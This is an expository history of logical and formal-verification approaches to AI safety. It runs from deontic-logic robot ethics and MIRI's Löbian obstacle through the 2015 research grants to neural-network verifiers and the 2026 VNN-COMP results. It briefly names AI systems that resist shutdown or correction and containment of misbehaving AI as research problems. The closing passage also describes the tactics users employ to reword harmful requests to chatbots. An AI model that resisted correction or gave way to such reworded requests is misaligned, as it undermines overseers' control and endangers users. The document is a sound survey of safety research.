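Researchers in machine ethics went beyond constraints on particular facts and tried to give machines moral principles. The 2005 machine ethics symposium of AAAI, the American AI society, included work on both utilitarian and rule-following robots. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), for example, suggested that a machine could use a consistency test based on Kant's ethics to classify actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory.

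*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that robots perform only actions they can prove permissible under an ethical code. People choose the code and write it in a deontic logic, which has symbols for obligation and permission. If the robot cannot reach a verdict, it stops and consults a human. Bringsjord and his colleagues preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still misbehave later.

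They illustrated the method with a hospital in 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and robot R2 looks after a patient who needs expensive pain medication. R1 could end the life support to obtain organs for five other people. R2 could delay the medication to save money. The example ranks the four possible outcomes, and the best is that neither robot does harm. An automated reasoner then tries to prove, for each of four ethical codes, that this outcome will follow:

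| Code | What the robots ought to do | Best outcome proved? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | no |
| J* | as in J, and R2 delays the medication | no |
| O | R2 does not delay the medication | no |
| O* | as in O, and R1 does not end life support | yes |

Code O fails because it leaves open what R1 will do. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots always meet their strictest obligations, and under that assumption O* keeps both patients safe. The proof is useful for finding gaps like the one in O. But O* passes because it leads to the outcome that people had already marked as best, so people still have to make the moral judgement when they write the code and rank the outcomes.

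Bringsjord and colleagues themselves raised the serious objection that the people around a robot will sometimes fail in their duties. They used a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. In the puzzle, Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient beforehand. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. In fact, Jones does not perform it. This situation is possible, but standard deontic logic implies that Jones both ought to tell the patient and ought not to, which is a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction in that logic, so a robot that relied on it could prove any action permissible.

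They replied that other deontic logics can handle such cases, and that they were working on adapting and automating them. This shows that the problem need not defeat the approach, but it did not solve the problem for the robot in their example. They also acknowledged that the approach cannot work where people are unable to formulate an ethical code, and recommended that nobody deploy robots in life-or-death situations without such a code.

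*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* later added that even a perfect ethical reasoner would fail if the robot's perception supplied it with false information. Weld and Etzioni's planner has the same weakness. In their logical sketch of Asimov's First Law, Bringsjord and colleagues write that a robot ought to prevent any state of affairs that is "Injurious" to a human, but they do not define that word. Weld and Etzioni instead require the user to name the facts that matter, such as whether a file is on tape. These facts cover far less of what people mean by harm, but a program can check them.

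### Replies to the call to arms

The direct replies to the 1994 paper came mainly from researchers who worked on software agents. Pynadath and Tambe (2001) presented *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* at a workshop on agents in Seattle. *Asimovian Multiagents*, by Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues, including Tambe, extended the discussion to mixed teams of humans and agents, and cited both Gordon and the earlier reply by Pynadath and Tambe. The 1994 paper had thus started a line of research, though part of its continuity came from Tambe's continued interest.

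By 2009 some roboticists doubted that Asimov's laws were the right starting point. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post from a rescue robotics group, announced an article by Robin Murphy and David Woods that offered alternative laws based on what people and robots could realistically do together. The post also reported that hate mail had already started. That year, the collection *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* reprinted Weld and Etzioni's paper, 15 years after it first appeared.

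## Logic and verification in the first long-term safety agendas, 2008 to 2016

Oren Etzioni, Milind Tambe and Diana Spears (formerly Gordon) had each worked on keeping software agents from doing harm. In 2008 they joined a panel on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned the panel as president of AAAI and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, 19 of whom met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

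Many panel members worked on machine learning or on decisions under uncertainty, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Thomas Dietterich. A few, such as Sheila McIlraith, worked on knowledge representation, and Selman had made his name partly with solvers for logical constraints. Almost no one represented formal methods. Spears had used a model checker on learning agents, but no member was primarily a verification specialist. The panel also included no one from the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit already concerned about machines more intelligent than people.

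*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves, and of any large-scale loss of control. They wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Even so, they agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Other subgroups recommended work on privacy, machines that explain their reasoning, malware that learns, and legal liability.

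Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman played down the parallel, because the biologists had faced fast-moving developments, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. The interim report named no verification method and proposed no programme to develop one. The panel's clearest legacy was the long-running Stanford project that Horvitz (2014) traced back to it in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

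### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

The Singularity Institute took the intelligence explosion much more seriously. For several years it mainly wrote for the public and co-hosted conferences. In 2013, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to highly theoretical technical research. One of its central research problems came from mathematical logic.

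Gordon had asked which small changes to an agent's plan leave a proof of its safety valid. MIRI's researchers asked about a much larger change, in which an agent builds a successor more intelligent than itself. The first agent cannot predict everything the successor will do, just as a weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves. It therefore has to trust the way the successor chooses actions without knowing what those actions will be. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this requirement Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

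Suppose that the first agent reasons in a formal system T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules, and acts only when it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The obvious argument in favour has three steps:

1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. The first agent can confirm this by reading the successor's program.
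2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. Therefore every action that the successor takes is safe.

Step 2 looks harmless, since the first agent relies on T for its own decisions. But the agent may act only on what it can prove, so it needs a proof of step 2 in T, and it needs one that covers every action b. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out for any consistent system that can express ordinary arithmetic. For any statement P,

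if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Let P be "pressing the red button is safe". T can prove step 2 for the red button only if it can already prove that pressing it is safe. If T proved step 2 for all actions, it would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones. If it also proved that some action was unsafe, it would be inconsistent.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. A method due to Kurt Gödel produces a sentence S equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". Now assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P".

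1. If T proves S, then T also proves that T proves S, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can carry out.
2. S and "T proves S" together imply P. So if T proves S, then T proves P.
3. T can follow this reasoning too, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
4. Together with the assumption, this means that T proves "if T proves S, then P".
5. That statement is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
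6. T therefore proves that T proves S and, by step 4, T proves P.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warned that a self-modifying agent with too strong a mechanism for trusting its successors becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while an agent with too weak a mechanism can't approve even obviously good ones. They were studying agents much like the Gödel machine, AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

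The difficulty also affects knowledge representation, where researchers use standard logics such as S5 and KD45 to describe what an agent knows or believes. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences like S, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

### Partial solutions

One workaround is to give the first agent a stronger system, T+, which is T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent that reasons in T+ can approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can only approve an agent with a system weaker than T, so the agents' reasoning gets weaker with each generation.

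Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI set out this difficulty in 2013 as "the Löbian obstacle" and gave two constructions that avoid the decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by the mathematician Nik Weaver, describes them as infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver also considered simpler restrictions, which are safer because they give up some of the benefits of self-improvement. The second agent might only prove theorems and never act, or a machine might be allowed to rewrite only certain parts of its code.

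A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, an introduction by Nate Soares of MIRI, suggested another restriction. The first agent would check only that its successor follows the same rule and will pass it on, without trying to conclude that the successor's actions are safe. The reader noted that no agent in the sequence could then improve its logic.

These results also have little bearing on agents that look for the best action. According to *Embedded Agency*, they apply only to limited ways of deciding, such as accepting any plan that is good enough.

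### An attempt in a proof assistant

Nearly all of this work was done on paper. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar of the University of Cambridge tried part of it in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015).

They used two copies of the logic. "Outer HOL" is the one that the proof assistant runs, and "inner HOL" is a description of the same logic inside it. They wanted to establish, for statements of a certain kind, that whatever inner HOL proves is true in outer HOL. The argument has two parts:

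- Kumar and others had already proved that anything provable in inner HOL is true in every model of it, meaning every interpretation that satisfies its axioms.
- Fallenstein and Kumar built one particular model whose objects match those of outer HOL. For an expression such as "the number after x", their program automatically proves that the inner version and the outer version have the same meaning.

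So if inner HOL proves a statement, the statement is true in the matching model, and therefore true outside it. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because Fallenstein and Kumar give outer HOL the additional assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists.

That assumption can justify only one step of trust, because inner HOL lacks it and so the argument can't be repeated there for a further copy. To allow repeated steps, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a technique called model polymorphism, which assumes an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals. They intended it for systems that replace themselves, including the part that does the replacing, while always keeping some safety property.

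The code worked and provided logical machinery that someone might later use to verify an agent, though it contained no agent itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a blog post about the result, justifies the work on the grounds that people who study only the theory may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. Fallenstein and Kumar did meet difficulties that the theory had not suggested, mainly with definitions in HOL that apply to many types of object at once. They presented their paper at ITP, a conference on interactive theorem proving, which brought a long-term safety idea to formal methods researchers in terms and tools they already used.

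### The research priorities of January 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days to discuss the future of AI. Russell and colleagues drafted their research priorities with input from the attendees, and an open letter supporting the priorities collected more than 8,000 signatures. Russell and colleagues quoted both the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its wish for research on verification. They argued that long-term work was justified as long as the chance of very capable AI was not negligible.

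They sorted the technical research under four headings and used the same headings for near-term and long-term problems:

| Heading | Question | Near-term examples | Long-term examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proofs about modular AI systems and learning agents | Proofs about systems that modify themselves |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Deciding what good behaviour means in each application | Systems that learn human values |
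| Security | How can we prevent deliberate manipulation? | Software without exploitable bugs | Containers for AI systems that may misbehave |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing control between a car and its driver | Systems that do not resist shutdown or correction |

Russell and colleagues had good reason to think that formal methods could contribute, because researchers had recently checked seL4, a complete operating-system kernel, against a formal specification. This gave strong assurance that the kernel would not crash or perform unsafe operations, and developers could build AI on top of such verified software. Russell and colleagues also wanted proofs about the AI systems themselves. They thought these most feasible for systems made of separate modules, where guarantees about the parts might combine into a guarantee about the whole. They admitted that nobody had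 a formal "algebra" for defining and comparing such designs.

Unlike a kernel, which runs on a known machine, a robot operates in surroundings that its designer only partly understands. One response is to prove that the robot acts correctly given what it believes, and leave open whether its beliefs are true. In the general form of a verification theorem given by Russell and colleagues, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ if the environment satisfies assumptions φ. For example, a proof that a car always stops in time might assume a dry road. On a wet road, the theorem would still be true, but it would not guarantee that the car stops in time.

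Systems that learned were even harder to verify. The available statistical guarantees mostly covered unrealistically simple settings, and even there they required too many examples to be useful. Russell and colleagues could cite only three works on verifying neural networks.

Two requests concerned the long term. The first was for ways to verify systems that improve themselves. They cited Fallenstein, Soares and Weaver on the problem of self-trust, and wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could overcome it or whether other equally strong verification methods would run into similar trouble. The second was for a theory that connects a specification to physical states of affairs, since engineers find it hard to apply formal verification to physical systems.

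Verification came first on the list, and the references included work by Weld and Etzioni and by Spears, as well as at least eight papers by MIRI researchers. But the same document proposed that a system might learn what people want by observing them, because writing down human preferences in full might be impractical. The system would then learn part of its own specification, which weakens the case for starting with proofs.

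### What the 2015 grants paid for

Elon Musk gave $10 million for research along these lines, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants, who had together asked for $105 million. It announced a total of about $7 million, though the individual awards listed in its *Making a Difference* (2015) add up to $6.7 million.

Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes a summary of each project, so it is possible to estimate how much of the money went to verification, logic and knowledge representation. The classification below counts a project in these fields if its summary describes plans for either proofs about programs or systems, or explicit rules, constraints or other symbolic descriptions for a program to reason with. The researcher's background does not matter. Moshe Vardi, for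 instance, is one of the best-known researchers in formal verification, but his grant is not counted because it paid for a one-day summit on AI and jobs.

| Type of project | Number | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, logic or knowledge representation | 5 | $0.81 million | 12% |
| Borderline | 4 | $0.80 million | 12% |
| Other technical research | 14 | $2.19 million | 33% |
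| Policy, economics, forecasting and education | 14 | $2.90 million | 43% |

The five clear cases are:

- **Alex Aiken ($100,813)** proposed a system that generates algorithms for updating beliefs and proves that they obey the laws of probability.
- **André Platzer ($200,000)** wanted to reduce the labour of verifying machines that combine software with physical motion. His tool, KeYmaera, had already helped to analyse a collision avoidance system for aircraft.
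- **Ramana Kumar ($36,750)** planned to build toy agents that reason about their own modifications.
- **Francesca Rossi ($275,000)** planned to express ethical principles as ranked constraints, with a procedure for resolving conflicts between them.
- **Daniel Weld ($200,000)** returned to the question of his 1994 paper. His summary complains that planning algorithms still cannot tell good side effects from bad ones.

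The borderline projects are Stefano Ermon's certificates of accuracy for probability estimates, Long Ouyang's work on generating programs from a user's examples, Manuela Veloso's explanations for robots' decisions, and MIRI's project, which received $250,000. The summary of MIRI's project describes "formal foundations" and toy models but doesn't mention logic or proof. A looser criterion would include all four and bring the count to nine.

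The share also depends on which total is used. One policy centre, led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford, received $1.5 million. Of the money for technical research alone, the five clear cases received 21%, and all nine received 42%. Logic and verification therefore had a substantial share of the technical programme, but most of the technical projects were on other topics.

One of those other projects directly challenged the logical approach. Bas Steunebrink's team at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA objected that proofs rest on idealised assumptions and that Löb's theorem makes proof-based agents progressively lose trust in their successors. They also argued that finding a change that is both worthwhile and provably safe takes either great foresight or an impossibly long search. They proposed systems that make small, reversible changes and keep those that experience supports. Steunebrink received $196,650,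 more than five times as much as Kumar.

### What came of them

Kumar's grant led to further work on the code, and the *hol-reflection* repository credits the grant by number. But the main published result was already complete when MIRI announced that the grant would pay for the next step, the toy agents. The paper therefore does not cover most of what the grant was meant to test.

The programme also had effects closer to machine learning. Jacob Steinhardt, whose listed grant was for a summer school for gifted teenagers, ran a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016 with the programme's support. Stuart Russell, another grantee, urged the US National Science Foundation to include language similar to the grant programme's in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy understood that the foundation had contacted him partly because of the open letter, but was unsure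 whether the grants had also played a part.

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after the projects had run for a year and a half. The Future of Life Institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy, thought four projects especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. The reviewers had not studied the projects in depth and mostly avoided naming them, so the review can't be used to compare the logical projects with the rest.

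They had also become more worried that researchers in such competitions could describe their existing work as relevant to safety and then carry on as before. This risk applies particularly to established fields such as formal methods, where a verification project can easily sound like a safety project. But a funder may want researchers to continue their existing work if the methods are useful.

### Why the logical strand lost its central place

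The grants did not fully reflect AI's move toward deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. In explaining its contribution, Open Philanthropy wrote that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented". It suspected that this was partly due to pressure to keep budgets low, since some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew.

Critics of proof-based agents had already pointed out that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made this argument in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). His deeper objection was that if an agent's goal concerns the outside world, any proof about that goal depends on assumed probabilities for what the agent will observe, so the proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions.

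This objection is strong against claims of certainty about the world, but weaker against the original problem of how an agent could justify trusting a successor even if the agent's assumptions were correct. In its grant summary, MIRI defended such idealised work by comparing it to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation in 1903, long before anyone could fly to space. But Tsiolkovsky's equation described the kind of machine that people later built. A trained neural network does not look for a proof before it acts, so Löb's theorem does not directly limit what it does. The theorem would matter again if engineers made such a network justify its changes by proof.

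Open Philanthropy also had what it later called "strong reservations" when it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It was not convinced that MIRI's approach was worth as much as other directions, and it found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. That year Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda that started from machine learning systems. Amodei had served on the review panel for the 2015 grants. Lack of money alone cannot explain the shift, since Open Philanthropy renewed and increased its support for MIRI in 2017.

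Work on self-trust has continued with weaker requirements. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recall that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. They also sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

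## Proving properties of neural networks, 2010 to 2026

Researchers had been formally proving properties of trained networks for about five years when Russell and colleagues drafted their research priorities in 2015. An early demonstration used a network with three hidden neurons, the units between the input and the output. By 2026 the best tools could prove certain properties of a network with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it is still hard to decide which properties are worth proving.

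### A robot arm and three hidden neurons

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) wanted to prove that a network's output stays within a given range for every permitted input. They believed they were the first to verify a trained neural network. They knew Gordon's work on learning agents but could not use it, because Gordon's agents move between separate states, while a network computes with continuous numbers.

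Their network predicted the position of an industrial robot arm from the angles of its six joints. They trained it on 141 simulated positions, all within 0.35 metres of the centre along one axis, and wanted its predictions to stay within the same range. The network was good by the usual measure, with a typical error of 2.4 centimetres.

Each hidden neuron applied a smooth S-shaped curve, which is hard for a solver to handle exactly. Pulina and Tacchella therefore covered the curve with a row of boxes and let the solver reason about the boxes. The curve lies entirely inside them, so if no combination of points in the boxes gives an output outside the range, the network cannot give one either. But the solver may also raise a false alarm, by using a corner of a box that the curve never passes through. Their program, NeVer, deals with false alarms in a loop:

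1. It covers the curve with wide boxes and asks the solver for a violation.
2. If there is none, the property is proved.
3. If there is one, the program runs the real network on the suspect input. An output outside the range is a genuine counterexample.
4. Otherwise the alarm was false, and the program makes the boxes narrower and starts again.

NeVer found inputs for which the prediction exceeded 0.55 metres, and proved that no prediction exceeds 0.575 metres. The proved range was 64% wider than the desired one. For one set of joint angles, the network predicted 0.484 metres when the correct answer was 0.17, an error that its average performance did not reveal.

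The false alarms were useful for training. When Pulina and Tacchella added one of them to the training data, with the correct position from the simulator, they could prove a range of 0.40 metres for the new network. Adding a second reduced the range to 0.355 metres. For ten comparison networks, each trained with one random extra example instead of the first false alarm, they could prove only ranges of 0.47 to 0.60 metres. But after retraining, they sometimes could not prove a bound that had held for the old network.

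The method became much slower as the boxes got smaller. One check took 0.13 seconds with boxes of width 0.5, 30 seconds with width 0.05, and 27 hours with width 0.005. Later work by the same researchers handled networks with about 20 hidden neurons.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that very small changes to a picture could make a network misclassify it. These altered inputs, called adversarial examples, gave verification researchers a problem suited to their methods, because testing can find an adversarial example but cannot show that there are none. The absence of adversarial examples near a given input, called local robustness, is also easy to state formally because it does not require a definition of the objects being classified.

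By 2017 several groups were trying to prove properties of neural networks. One method considered only neighbourhoods around an input so small that every unit in the network stayed in the same state. Another replaced the neighbourhood with a finite set of points, so its proofs held only if those points represented the rest. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) avoided both restrictions in *Reluplex* and tested their method on networks that engineers were considering for aircraft.

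### Splitting a network into cases

Most of these networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit with a positive input is active and passes the input on unchanged, while a unit with a negative input is inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse.

Take a network with two such units that computes

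y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose that y must be at most 1.5. The simplest check works out an interval for each unit separately. Both units output something between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This is true but does not settle the question. Splitting the inputs at x = 0 does:

- If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0. So y = x, which is at most 1.
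- If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. So y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y is never more than 1 and the property holds.

With 300 units there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that no method is likely to avoid this kind of growth for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let p, q and r each be 0 for false or 1 for true. The statement "p or q or r" becomes

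1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this number for each of n statements and add up the results. Its output can reach n only if some choice of values makes all the statements true. A few extra units force the inputs to be close to 0 or 1. Anyone who could quickly settle what such networks can output could therefore quickly solve all these puzzles, and no known algorithm does that.

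This result concerns the worst case, and Reluplex was designed to do better on typical networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Reluplex gives every unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows them to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Reluplex also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and if it finds that a unit's input can't be negative, it doesn't need to split that unit. Often it split about 10% of the units and could then work out the state of all the others.

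### Checking a collision avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and weak and strong turns to the left and right.

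Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions. With four hours for each question, none of the five answered more than three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. They then checked ten more demanding properties, including these:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder is far away and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
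| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder is near and approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | Out of time on the 1 network checked |
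| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network checked |

The last counterexample was a real fault, in which the network differed from the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row revealed a mistake in the specification instead. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and on reflection this was acceptable.

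The proofs in the first row took four and a half days of computing, and a single proof about one network took 50 hours. The proofs cover only the advice the networks give. Katz and colleagues point out that someone would still have to prove that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, and they suggest combining their method with an existing analysis of the aircraft's motion.

The proof that Reluplex is sound assumes exact arithmetic, but the program rounded its numbers because exact arithmetic was too slow. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

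### Replacing intervals with lines

Today's leading verifiers start with a quick overestimate and split only where necessary. They calculate the overestimate layer by layer through the network, a method called bound propagation. Intervals are the simplest bounds, but they discard information. In the example above, they allow both units to output 1 at once, although one does so only when x = 1 and the other only when x = −1.

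Straight lines preserve the connection. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting. In a network with many layers the lines are less accurate, because the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up from layer to layer. Verifiers therefore combine bound propagation with a search called branch and bound:

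1. Calculate bounds on the output. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Look for a counterexample, usually with the same methods that attackers use. If there is one, stop.
3. Otherwise choose a unit whose state is uncertain and treat its two states as separate cases. In a network with few inputs, it can be better to cut the range of an input in half.
4. Repeat these steps for each case until none is left or time runs out.

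A team from several universities developed α,β-CROWN, the best-known verifier of this type. It applies machine learning tools to formal verification. It chooses the slopes of its lines by gradient ascent, which is essentially how developers train networks, and it runs on graphics processors with the machine learning library PyTorch.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound in this way. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools answered all of them, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement since 2017, but getting from hours to seconds also required better algorithms.

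### Training networks so that proofs succeed

Verifiers do badly on networks that nobody trained with proofs in mind. Machine learning researchers responded by changing the training, and Sven Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 how far simple intervals could go. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on each example. Certified training also considers the neighbourhood of the example:

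1. Calculate intervals for the network's outputs over the whole neighbourhood.
2. Take the worst outputs that the intervals allow, with the lowest score for the correct label and the highest scores for the others.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on those worst outputs.

If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, the network is proved robust around that example. Calculating the intervals involves additions, multiplications and maximums, so a training algorithm can work with this calculation as easily as with the network itself. Training gradually produces a network for which crude bounds are accurate enough. Pulina and Tacchella had also used intervals and fed a verifier's results back into training, but interval arithmetic is a standard technique, so the similarity does not show that anyone borrowed from them.

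Training on intervals alone constrains the network too much, so newer methods combine the interval error with the error on actual adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A permitted change of 2/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may shift by up to 2.

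| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Correct on unaltered pictures | Proved correct for every permitted change | Verifier out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

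Ordinary networks label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so developers give up a lot of accuracy for the guarantee. Part of the problem is now the verifier, which ran out of time on 14.3% of the wide network's pictures. The wide network seems less robust than the standard one, but if it is robust on all of those pictures, its true figure is 74.6%, more than the standard network could reach.

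The two communities still approach the subject separately. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes training a network to have a property and verifying that it does as "two parallel pipelines", and says that only verification has a formal language for stating the property.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition asked 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, which means that it answered 94% of the questions. Almost a third of the questions were about two small sentence classifiers, so the results for individual groups of networks are more informative:

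| Network and property | Parameters | Proved | False | Unanswered or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier: the label stays the same when some or all pixels change slightly | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generator: a generated picture shows a vehicle at roughly the requested distance | up to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Traffic sign classifier with binary weights: the label stays the same | up to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
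| Power grid planner: the plan breaks physical limits by no more than a set amount | up to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers: the label stays the same | up to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

α,β-CROWN proved every property in the competition for VGG16, the largest network, but failed on more than a third of the problems about transformers with fewer than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to bound because they multiply variable quantities together and use more complicated functions than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the transformer problems, had also removed the easy cases, whereas some of the VGG16 properties allowed only a single pixel to change.

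The difficulty of proving properties of a ReLU network also depends heavily on the number of units whose state is uncertain. For one benchmark, researchers rewrote existing networks to compute exactly the same functions with more uncertain units, and the same properties became harder to prove.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This is weak evidence that it can verify transformers, because the question designers had removed pictures with known adversarial examples, so a tool that wrongly declared everything safe would have been hard to detect. ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

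Errors of this kind are a serious problem for a field that aims to provide guarantees. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, and the competition includes questions with known answers. Some of these are logic puzzles encoded as networks, much as in the proof by Katz and colleagues. Others contain counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss, and even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result on these. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave no incorrect results in the main track and answered only 56 fewer questions than the winner. Developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

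A better safeguard would be for each verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

Rounding also remains a difficulty because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while deployed networks round their results. A proven property may therefore fail in the running program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) concludes that existing network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software. It provides 912 test problems for verifiers that examine the network's program code directly, but the largest networks in these problems have only about 170,000 parameters.

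Engineers outside the research community can already use the leading tool. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows users of MATLAB, a widely used engineering program, how to repeat the aircraft proofs.

### Is local robustness worth proving?

People who worry about chatbots mostly worry about things other than small numerical changes, such as a user who wants help with a crime and rewords the request, invents a story around it or spreads it over several messages. Two requests with the same meaning may have very different numerical representations, while adding the word "not" may reverse the meaning but change the representation only a little. A chatbot that always gave dangerous advice would also be perfectly robust, like the network that labels every picture "cupboard".

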